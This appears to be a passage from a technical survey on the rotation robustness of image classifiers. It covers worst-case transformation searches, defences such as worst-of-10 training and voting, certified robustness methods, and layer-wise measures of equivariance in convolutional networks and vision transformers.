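Searching a grid becomes slow as the number of transformations grows. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced a faster approximation called ManiFool. It calculates which pixel change would most quickly reduce the classifier's preference for its current label, then applies the small rotation, shift or resizing that comes closest to that change. It repeats these steps until the label changes. ManiFool runs this search for each of the most likely alternative labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

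ManiFool may miss the shortest path and so make the classifier look more invariant than it is. On MNIST, its scores were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's. For rotation, shift and size changes together, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image, while Manitest took 29.5. This speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test ImageNet networks. Deeper networks scored higher within the VGG and ResNet families, but ResNet-18 scored lower than the shallower VGG-16. When they replaced the shortest transformations with random ones of a given length, the order changed somewhat, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better relative to the VGG networks. The two kinds of score were still correlated overall.

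### Searching 775 combinations

Neither Manitest nor ManiFool came with published scores for rotation alone, and neither score is in degrees. Engstrom and colleagues, in a 2017 study that appeared in revised form in 2019, tested more directly whether small rotations and shifts can make a classifier wrong. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for their ImageNet pictures. They tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

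Rotation alone did less damage, but still far more than an average would suggest:

| Standard network | Upright | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 60.4% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random rotation lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points and the worst one lowers it by 31. About 41% of the photographs that the network classifies correctly when upright are therefore misclassified at one or more angles within 30 degrees. Rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does on all three datasets. The two also reinforce each other. On MNIST, the separate searches over rotations and shifts found errors on at most 39% of digits in total, while the combined search found errors on 74%. The network therefore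 classified at least 35% of the digits correctly under every rotation and every shift that Engstrom and colleagues tried separately, but misclassified them under some combination of the two.

Checking a grid of 775 versions of every image is crude, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet more than gradient search, the usual way to find damaging changes to an image. For rotations and shifts, gradient search starts from a random combination of the two, calculates which small adjustment would increase the network's error most, takes a step in that direction and repeats. This method works very well for tiny changes to individual pixels, but 200 steps of it on rotations and shifts left accuracy at 63.1%. Trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 47.8%, and the grid lowered it to 31.4%.

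Plots of the error against angle and shift show why. They have many peaks, most of them low, and a search that only climbs stops at the top of whichever peak it started on. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. This casts some doubt on ManiFool, which also relies on gradients. Its close agreement with Manitest was measured on digits, and Engstrom and colleagues note that it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the true worst case.

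Training an MNIST network to withstand changes in individual pixels did not make it noticeably more resistant to rotation. It scored 72.0% under the worst rotation, about the same as the standard network, and only 1.2% under the worst combination.

### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues tried three defences. The first, ordinary augmentation, randomly rotates and shifts each training image. The second, worst-of-10 training, draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the largest error. It takes roughly six times as long as standard training. The third, majority voting, runs the unchanged network on several randomly transformed copies of the test image, rotated by up to 15 degrees, and returns the most common answer.

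| Data and training | Upright | Worst rotation | Worst combination | Worst combination, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 71.0% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| MNIST, random | 99.5% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 24.7% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 76.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
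| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 45.0% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 47.3% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 61.1% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered upright accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-10 training preserved upright accuracy and raised worst-rotation accuracy by 16 points. Voting helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but made the standard MNIST network worse. It can also reduce accuracy on upright images, as it did for the standard CIFAR-10 network, which fell from 92.6% to 80.4%.

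Voting rotates the image again, so an image that arrives turned by 30 degrees may reach the network turned by as much as 45. Training on a wider range of rotations should therefore work well with voting, and it did on CIFAR-10, where worst-of-10 training with rotations up to 40 degrees, combined with voting, reached 81.5% accuracy under the worst combination.

Kanbak and colleagues got a similar result with ManiFool. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra pass on images that ManiFool had transformed just enough to change the label. The network's ManiFool score for affine transformations, which include rotation, stretching and slanting, rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass on randomly transformed images gave a score of 1.55, and one on the original images gave 1.10.

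### Worst-case tests of transformers

All of these networks are convolutional. Worst-case tests of vision transformers seem to be rare. In a broad one, Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, 2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and size changes up to 10%. Their program, GeoRobust, treats the allowed combinations as a box, tests the network at the centre, divides the most promising parts of the box into thirds and repeats. Unlike gradient search, it keeps exploring the whole box, so it does not get stuck at a local optimum.

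| Model | Upright | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Larger vision transformer, same patches | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Swin Transformer | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| BEiT | 83.8% | 56.4% |
| Larger BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust. That holds for the larger versions of the two transformers in the table, but ResNet50, with 26 million parameters, beats the basic vision transformer, which has 86 million. Training probably matters as well. BEiT, a vision transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden patches, did 15 points better than the ordinary one. The study used ready-made models that had been trained in different ways, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that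 of architecture.

The GeoRobust study's only ImageNet result for rotation alone is for a ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 74% on upright images to 58% under the worst rotation within 20 degrees. The study also lists "verified" accuracies, such as 34.2% for the basic vision transformer under all three transformations. GeoRobust derives these from the steepest slope it measured between the points it tested. A steeper slope could lie between those points, so the "verified" accuracies are estimates and aren't guaranteed.

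### Proving that no angle fails

A search over rotation angles can find errors but cannot prove that there are none, because a label that is the same at 2 and 4 degrees could still change at 3.1. To rule this out, researchers compute a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction stays correct at every angle in an interval.

One method bounds each class's score over a small range of angles, say 0 to 1 degree. It finds the lowest and highest value each pixel can have within that range, then passes these intervals through the network layer by layer to get the bounds on the scores. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no angle in the range can change the predicted class.

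Plain intervals are often too loose for this to succeed. Suppose two pixels both rise from 0.4 to 0.6 as the angle goes from 0 to 1 degree, always staying equal, and a filter subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods bound each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle t:

A t + B ≤ pixel(t) ≤ A′ t + B′.

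In the example, both pixels follow the line 0.4 + 0.2t, and the subtraction correctly gives 0.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, find such lines for every pixel at once on a graphics processor. They calculate each pixel's value at a few angles and fit a line just below those values. The value could still fall below the line between these angles, so they lower the line by a safety margin. To set this margin, they compute a limit L on how much the gap between the value and the line can change per degree, then divide the range of angles into many narrow slices and check the gap at the centre of each. Within a slice w degrees wide, the gap can be at most Lw/2 smaller than at the centre.

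Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces, each with its own proof, tightens the bounds. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces, which was every image the network classified correctly when upright. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG, the earlier method they built on.

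Randomised smoothing instead builds a new classifier that is easier to certify. This classifier runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for copies altered by random pixel noise. The method works for networks of any architecture and size, whereas methods based on bounds have struggled with large networks.

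Fischer and colleagues extended the idea to random angles. Let the angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, let the network give the most common answer with probability at least p_A, and let every other answer have probability at most p_B. If rotations combined perfectly, the majority answer could not change for any rotation smaller than

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, r is 15 × (0.84 + 0.84), or about 25 degrees. The reasoning is that a small extra rotation only slides the bell curve along slightly, which can shift only a limited share of the votes.

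Rotating an image twice with interpolation does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the pixel difference and add a second vote, over pixel noise, so that the classifier ignores differences up to that bound. *TSS* avoids combining rotations by certifying the image against pixel changes at many closely spaced angles, 556 in one CIFAR-10 setting. It then calculates how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled image. If the certified pixel distance at every sampled angle is larger than this, the proof covers the whole range.

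The table gives the share of test images that are certified and correctly classified. The first two rows come from methods based on bounds, and the last two are older results from smoothing.

| Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 98% (±30°) | 65% (±10°) | 18% (±5°, TinyImageNet) |
| *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) | 61% (0 to 5°) | 69% (0 to 5°) | 0% (0 to 5°, traffic signs) |
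| *TSS* | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°, ImageNet) |
| Fischer and colleagues | 85% (±30°) | 25% (±30°) | 50% (±30°, ten-class version of ImageNet) |

The rows describe different networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The rows from Cohen and colleagues use only the first 100 test images. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74 of these images when upright, so at most 9 of those 74 can be misclassified at some angle within 10 degrees.

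### What the guarantee covers

The share of images certified to stay correctly classified under rotation is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and the share still correct after a search for failures is an upper limit. For CIFAR-10 rotations up to 30 degrees, *TSS* certified 63.6% of images and reported that 69.4% were still correct under its own attacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues later lowered the upper limit to 66.4% with a grid search on the released model. If both teams tested the same classifier and images, worst-case accuracy is between 63.6% and 66.4%, and the original attacks missed some failures.

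An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose or the computation too slow. The 0% for traffic signs therefore does not mean that a 5-degree roll fools the network on every sign. Across six kinds of camera movement, 178 of the traffic-sign computations ran out of time.

With smoothing, the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the underlying network, and holds with high probability rather than certainty. Fischer and colleagues also had to estimate the interpolation error on ImageNet images from random samples, so those certificates formally cover only randomly chosen rotations. A certificate also may not make a classifier much harder to fool. Under the strongest attacks in *TSS*, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.0% for an ordinary network. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed classifier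 kept 69.4% and the ordinary network 21.4%.

Most certificates start from the upright test image and cover its rotated copies. But a deployed system receives an image that may already be rotated, and has no access to the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee about a test set from one about an individual incoming image, which must show that the unseen original would have received the same label. They achieved the individual guarantee, with high probability, for 91 of 100 MNIST digits that they had rotated by up to 30 degrees to cause errors.

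Every certificate also assumes a particular way of rotating images, such as bilinear interpolation with a circular mask, and covers no other change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* certifies its CIFAR-10 network on 69% of images when the camera rolls by up to 5 degrees, but on 7% when the camera turns sideways by the same amount.

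## Where inside a network does rotation invariance arise?

A classifier that gives the same answer when an image is rotated could become invariant at any depth. Its early filters may respond to patterns that look the same at every orientation, such as spots. Its layers may instead have a separate unit for each orientation of a pattern, until a later layer adds the units' outputs together. A third possibility is that its features change a great deal when the image is rotated, and only the last layers remove the effect. Studies of trained networks have found signs of all three. A stable final answer does not require stable or equivariant features in the early and middle layers.

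### Rotated copies of one feature

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined single units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network's early layers contain families of units that detect the same pattern at different angles, including a family of ten curve detectors. If an image patch strongly activates one curve detector, rotating the patch activates the others in turn. The family is therefore approximately equivariant to rotation, although nobody built this property into the network.

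A later unit can combine such a family of rotated copies into an invariant feature. In InceptionV1, circle detectors take input from curve detectors, each at the place on the rim where a curve of that orientation would lie. If an arc of the circle turns by 36 degrees about the centre, it activates the next curve detector at the next place on the rim, and the circle detector receives about the same total input. Olah and colleagues found similar wiring for spots of one colour surrounded by another, sometimes directly after the layer that created the rotated copies, so some invariance arises early. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right, become common. This is probably because the training photographs contain curves at every angle but few upside-down dogs.

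Hand-picked units can't show how common rotated copies are. Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore developed a measure for whole layers, which Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, also used. For a quarter turn g and a channel c,

invariance = corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c ),

equivariance = max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ ),

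where f(x)_c is the map of channel c and corr is the Pearson correlation. The invariance score compares each map with the turned map of the same channel, as the channelwise G-EED does. The equivariance score takes the best match among all channels, so it is also high if another channel holds a rotated copy. Searching many channels for the best match also raises the score somewhat by chance, especially in wide layers.

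Bruintjes and colleagues used correlation because cosine similarity depends on the average activation, which differs between layers. In a ResNet-44, the cosine-based scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the correlation-based scores.

They then trained a seven-layer convolutional network on six classes of handwritten digits in three ways: with upright digits, with digits rotated by random quarter turns, and with rotated digits whose orientation the network also had to predict. In all three cases, the early and middle layers were much more equivariant than invariant, consistent with the rotated copies of features in InceptionV1. Equivariance fell with depth, and the three networks were similar until the late layers. The scores of the two networks trained on rotated digits rose only at the end, after each feature map was averaged over all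 positions, so training on rotated digits mainly changed the last part of the network.

The same pattern appeared in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which combines patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The transformer had low rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers but the highest of all six models after pooling. ResNeXT-101 and Inception-v3, both convolutional, had the most in their intermediate layers and the least after pooling. Motyka concludes that a network can make invariant predictions without equivariant intermediate features. Equivariance before pooling had almost no correlation with accuracy (about 0.1), though six models are too few to settle whether the two are related.

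### Dividing the error among layers

Correlations between maps show how a layer responds to rotation, but not how much that response matters for the output. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, introduced the local equivariance error (LEE), which can assign the error at the output to individual layers. Let R_t rotate an image by the angle t. For a classifier F with K class probabilities, the Lie derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the image starts to turn:

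L F(x) = d/dt F(R_t x) at t = 0.

The LEE is the average of ‖L F(x)‖² / K over the test images, and lower is better. Suppose a two-class network's probability for "cat" falls by 0.01 per degree of rotation. The derivative is (−0.01, 0.01) and its squared length is 0.0002, so the image's value is 0.0001 before averaging. If angles are measured in radians, as in the code that Gruver and colleagues published, the same image's value is 0.33.

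A layer h that produces maps should let them turn with the image, so the calculation rotates its output back before differentiating:

L h(x) = d/dt R_(−t) h(R_t x) at t = 0.

This is zero if the maps do nothing except turn. If the rest of the network is a function f, so that F(x) = f(h(x)), the chain rule gives

L F(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + J_f · (L h)(x),

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f, which describes how f passes on small changes in its input. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term per layer: the error that the layer itself creates, multiplied by the derivatives of all later layers. Suppose an early layer creates an error of 3 and the later layers shrink it to a tenth, so that it contributes 0.3 to the output. If a late layer contributes 0.2, the total is 0.5, or 0.1 if the two errors have opposite signs. Gruver and colleagues report the size of each contribution without its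 sign, so the contributions can add up to more than the network's actual error.

### How one sine wave goes wrong

Much of this error comes from aliasing, which even a function that treats every pixel separately can cause. A row of 16 pixels can hold waves of up to 8 cycles. Take a wave with 6 cycles, sin θ with θ = 2π · 6x, where x runs from 0 to 1 along the row. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns it into

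1/π + ½ sin θ − (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − …

The flattened wave has sharp corners, which introduce higher frequencies. The term cos 2θ has 12 cycles, more than the grid can represent. At pixel k its value is cos(2π · 12k/16), which equals cos(2π · 4k/16) for every whole number k, so the stored values are those of a wave with 4 cycles.

The false wave moves the wrong way when the image moves. If the input shifts right by a quarter of a pixel, the 12-cycle wave shifts with it, but the false 4-cycle wave on the grid shifts left by three quarters of a pixel. After a shift of one whole pixel, the false wave has moved left by three pixels. Because it repeats every four pixels, this is the same as moving right by one, and the error vanishes. Tests that shift images only by whole pixels therefore miss this error.

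A rotation by a small angle moves most points by a fraction of a pixel, so it also reveals aliasing in the activation functions. A quarter turn does not reveal it, because every pixel lands exactly on another pixel. A network can therefore have a large LEE because of this aliasing even if its activation functions cause no error in a test with quarter turns.

Downsampling causes aliasing more directly. If a layer keeps every second pixel, the row of 16 becomes a row of 8, which can hold at most 4 cycles, so the original 6-cycle wave turns into one with 2 cycles.

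### Which operations contribute most

Gruver and colleagues first divided the error under image shifts among the network's operations. In convolutional networks, much of it came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, the largest single contribution came from the patch embedding, which reduces each patch to one position on a much coarser grid. The rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear operations: self-attention, the small networks that process each patch vector, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread.

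They show how the error under rotation is divided among layer types only for ResNet-50, where each type's share was nearly the same as under scaling and shifts. They take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of the error for all three transformations. The similarity is surprising at first because convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotation, so one might expect convolutional layers to have a larger share under rotation.

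A likely reason is that a very small rotation acts on most of the image almost like a shift. Rotating by one degree moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels, but the corners of the patch under a three-by-three filter move only 0.02 pixels relative to its middle. The rotation LEE may therefore largely measure sensitivity to local shifts. It is also a poor guide to turns of 45 or 90 degrees, where the contents of each filter change greatly.

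Other studies found aliasing inside the layers. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work traced a loss of shift equivariance in ConvNeXt to its layer normalisation, which divides the features at each position by their own standard deviation. The proposed remedy was to use one standard deviation for the whole map. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) found that errors grew with depth even in networks designed to be equivariant. Filtering out the finest detail before downsampling reduced these errors at all three layers examined.

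The layer-by-layer division can mislead for networks like InceptionV1 because it assumes that rotating an image rotates each feature map but leaves activity in the same channel. If the rotation moves activity from one curve detector to the next, the calculation counts this as an error in that layer. It then assigns an equal error of opposite sign to a later layer that sums the curve detectors. The total for the network is correct because the two errors cancel, but each layer looks faulty.

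*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) showed that a wrong assumption about the output can make a score badly misleading. Its experiments used sets of points instead of images and divided the derivative by the size of the features. An exactly equivariant network got the worst score (1.00) because its features turned in a way the score did not account for. An untrained network got the best score (0.25) because its features hardly responded to anything.

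### SEIS: is the information lost or only moved?

When a layer's features change under rotation, the network may have lost information about the image or moved it elsewhere. *SEIS* introduced two scores that distinguish lost information from information that has moved across the feature grid. Computing them requires neither labels nor the rotation angle.

The calculation starts with a layer's activations for a batch of b images, where the layer has c channels and maps of h by w positions. These activations form a matrix A with one row per position and one column for each combination of image and channel. For 100 images and 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, A has 49 rows and 204,800 columns. A second matrix A′ holds the activations for the transformed images in the same order.

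Many rows of A are nearly redundant because neighbouring positions have similar values. Singular value decomposition finds the patterns across the grid that account for most of the variation, such as "top brighter than bottom". The method keeps only enough of these patterns to explain 99% of the variance in each matrix, which removes noise that would make the next step unstable.

Canonical correlation analysis then looks for weights w on the patterns of A and weights v on the patterns of A′ so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible over all columns. It repeats the search for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With r pairs and correlations ρ_1 to ρ_r, the scores are

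S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρ_i,

S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρ_i · |cos(w_i, v_i)|,

where cos is the cosine similarity. S_equiv is high if a linear formula can recover the original maps from the transformed ones. S_inv is high only if the matching information also sits at the same positions.

Suppose a quarter turn moves everything in the top left corner of a map to the top right. The values in the two corners correlate perfectly, so this pair adds 1 to the sum for S_equiv. But all of w's weight is on the top left and all of v's is on the top right, so their cosine is 0 and the pair adds nothing to S_inv. This calculation requires w and v to be weights on grid positions. The published formula instead compares weights on the reduced patterns, and taken literally it would give a perfect S_inv to a map that has only been turned. The software presumably converts the weights back to positions, because the scores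 behaved as intended in a test with known answers. On maps from a network for handwritten digits, both scores were close to 1 when the maps were identical. When the maps themselves were turned, shifted or resized, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 and S_inv dropped sharply. Both scores were near zero for random data.

S_inv is a stricter measure of invariance than the one Bruintjes and colleagues use. Their measure treats a channel that detects spots as invariant even though its feature map rotates with the image, whereas S_inv falls when the map rotates.

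### How the scores change with depth

*SEIS* applied the scores to models trained on ImageNet, using images from ten ImageNet classes. The transformations combined rotations of up to 15 degrees with shifts of up to 5% of the image size and scale changes of up to 10%, so none of the results isolates the effect of rotation.

| Model | S_equiv from first to last layer | S_inv |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | 0.14 at the end |
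| EfficientNet-B0 | relatively high throughout | 0.28 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

In the convolutional networks, positional information becomes harder to recover with depth, and S_inv rises only towards the end. In the vision transformer (ViT-B/16), S_inv stays close to zero. This does not show that the transformer's predictions are less stable, because the scores left out the class token, which feeds the classification layer but belongs to no position in the image. The scores also leave out the effect of global averaging in a convolutional network, which comes after the last map they can measure. If a feature moves from one corner to another, S_inv drops but the average of the map stays the same.

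Grid size probably matters too. For standard 224-pixel images, the last maps of ResNet-101 have 7 by 7 positions, while the transformer keeps a 14-by-14 grid throughout. A 15-degree rotation moves a corner position by about 1.1 cells on the smaller grid and 2.4 on the larger one. Part of the late rise in the convolutional networks may therefore come from their coarser late maps, where the same rotation shifts features by fewer cells.

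*SEIS* also tracked a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the data, so later training hardly changed the profile.

Adding random rotations, shifts and changes of scale to the training images raised both scores. In the deepest layer, S_equiv was about 0.62 with these transformations and 0.45 without them, while S_inv was 0.41 with them and 0.28 without. The training and test transformations came from the same ranges, so the gain may not extend to larger angles. A separate run without the training transformations gave an S_inv of 0.34 instead of 0.28, so small differences in this score deserve little weight. The rise in S_equiv is more interesting, because a network could become more stable simply by discarding positional information.

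The training task also matters. Among networks with the same ResNet-50 body, those trained only to label images scored lower in their deepest shared layer than those trained to outline objects or to do both. *SEIS* attributes this to global averaging, which discards the positions of features, so training does not penalize a classifier for having features in the wrong place before that step.

### Positions or patch contents?

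*SEIS* found that removing the positional encoding from a trained ViT lowered average S_equiv from 0.56 to 0.47, although the encoding may seem an obvious obstacle to equivariance. The score was 0.46 with shuffled position vectors and 0.45 with random ones. S_inv stayed at 0.04 to 0.05 throughout. The network was not retrained after these changes, so it had to process input unlike its training data, which could explain the drop in S_equiv.

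*What DINO saw* (2026) points to the contents of the patches instead. It tested DINOv2 by turning each image by 90 degrees, computing the patch features, turning the grid of features back and using a linear layer to mark which object covers each patch. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456. For a version without positional encoding, it fell from 0.757 to 0.436. That version's score did not change when the test instead shifted the image and wrapped it around at the edges. Because that version ignores the order of the patches, rearranging them cannot explain its fall after a quarter turn, which leaves the rotated image content within each patch as the explanation. This fits the large role of the patch embedding in the results of Gruver and colleagues.

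### A blind spot for rotated copies

The SEIS scores have the same weakness as the division of LEE among layers. Schlesinger and colleagues found that SEIS counted features that had moved to new positions as preserved, but counted features that rotation had mixed across channels as lost. This happens because each column of A represents one channel and is compared only with the same channel in A′. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors are about 36 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so a rotation of at most 15 degrees would shift only part of the activity from one detector to the next. With quarter turns, the early layers of such a network might score much worse than 0.94.

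Schlesinger and colleagues instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of images in a given layer before and after the images are rotated. If rotation only moves activity between channels or positions, the similarities stay the same and CKA is 1. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a value of 1 does not prove equivariance. They tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and other ordinary designs on several tasks with quarter turns. Training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer, which agrees with the SEIS result for smaller angles. Colourising greyscale images was an exception, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

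### Features that keep the angle

If a network reached invariance by discarding orientation, its later features should contain no trace of the angle. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, looked for such traces with a psychology task in which people decide whether two pictures show the same object rotated or an object and its mirror image. The researchers ran 20,000 such pairs per task through four families of vision transformers, averaged the patch vectors at every layer and trained a small network to tell rotated pairs from mirrored ones.

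Accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the final layers. Transformers trained to classify images did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from captions or from images alone. Using the class token instead of the average of the patches lowered accuracy considerably. When a block figure was rotated through 360 degrees, the features in layer 16 of the largest DINO models formed a smooth ring ordered by angle, while those in layer 3 did not.

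This is only indirect evidence about rotation in the image plane. The tasks with block figures and with fruit on a table change the viewpoint, which brings new surfaces into view. Only the strings of letters rotate in the plane. Fully rotation-invariant features would solve that task perfectly if they responded to mirroring, so success on it does not prove that the features encode the angle of rotation.

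Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested whether a picture's rotation angle can be recovered from the output of an image encoder. They rotated pictures in one-degree steps, cropped away the empty corners, and trained a linear model to predict the sine and cosine of the angle from that output. For SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, the average error was below 3 degrees at angles left out of training. The same held for CLIP when they rotated only a round patch in the middle of the picture. The information about the angle was spread over tens of thousands of features.

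Gopinath and colleagues fitted a new formula for each picture or pair of pictures. With SigLIP, each formula had about 144 training examples and more than three million features, and most test angles were one degree from a training angle. The result shows that each picture's features contain the angle, but not that the network represents it the same way for all pictures.

*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a linear map can only partly predict how DINOv2's features change when an image is rotated. It explained 43% to 45% of the variance in the features after in-plane rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, compared with 71% to 80% after shifts.

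A network can encode an image's angle in its features and still give a stable prediction if its classification layer doesn't use that part of the embedding. The predicted class can also stay the same when the layer does use the angle t to some extent. For example, if the difference between the logits of two classes is 4 + cos t, it varies between 3 and 5 as the image turns, so the confidence varies between 0.95 and 0.99 but the predicted class never changes.

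Training does not always produce such a layer, because orientation can help a classifier. In the ConvNeXt-C4 networks built by Hölzl and colleagues, the embedding consists of four blocks that swap places when the image rotates by a quarter turn. The researchers replaced the classification layer's four sets of weights, one per block, with their average. The output then depends only on the sum of the blocks, which is exactly invariant to quarter turns. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points over nine datasets, and by 4.9 points for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Part of the loss may have come from altering the weights without retraining. But the trained classification layers clearly used the features' orientation, which also explains the networks' low consistency under quarter turns.

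## Are vision transformers more rotation invariant than convolutional networks?

Published comparisons do not show that either architecture is consistently more invariant to rotation. Which one ranks higher depends on the angle and on how invariance is scored. At moderate angles, a large model's advantage over a small one of the same architecture can exceed the gap between architectures. The training images seem to matter more than architecture or size, because most everyday photographs are upright, and training on them does little to make a network invariant to rotation.

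### The effect of training on upright photographs

Bouchacourt and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. They tested each network with ImageNet-trained weights and with random weights. They rotated the images at strengths numbered 0 (no rotation) to 9, but did not give the angles in degrees. They computed the normalised score (b − d)/b from cosine distances between embeddings.

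Training made the networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, but less invariant to rotation and to shear, which slants the image. The score is 1 − d/b, where d is the distance that rotation moves an embedding and b is the distance between the embeddings of unrelated images. The score therefore falls only if training increases d by a larger factor than it increases b. In the networks that Liang and colleagues measured, b was about 0.01 for a ResNet with random weights and 0.44 for a trained ResNet-18. If rotation moved the untrained network's embeddings by 0.004, its score would be 0.60, and the trained network would score lower only if rotation moved its embeddings by more than about 0.18.

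Bouchacourt and colleagues' explanation is that networks become invariant to the ways their training images vary. To test it, they took pairs of ImageNet pictures from the same class, transformed one picture in each pair and checked whether the two embeddings became more similar. Brightening one of two dog photographs may make it more like the other, because photographs of dogs differ in brightness, while rotating one of two photographs of upright cars should make them less alike. Of the transformations that increased similarity most, 78% changed the picture's appearance and 22% its geometry. For 64% of classes, no geometric change made the pictures more similar than leaving them unaltered.

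Transformations to which the networks had become more invariant were also more likely to rank in a class's top five. Rotation ranked first for velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, which also fits the explanation because these textiles have no upright position.

If the training images include no upside-down buses, a classifier gains nothing in training from giving upside-down and upright buses the same features, and it may gain from using orientation to tell classes apart. However, the evidence for this is correlational, and the effect of training may depend on the network and the rotation angles. Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in 45-degree steps and found that the embeddings of trained convolutional networks were more invariant than those of untrained ones.

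Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that architecture made little difference to invariance for most transformations. They plot the rotation results as curves, without giving numbers. The comparison between the two trained networks is also uneven, because the transformer was 80% accurate on ImageNet and the ResNet-18 only 70%, and the transformer has roughly 25 times as many parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

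### Local error in 410 models

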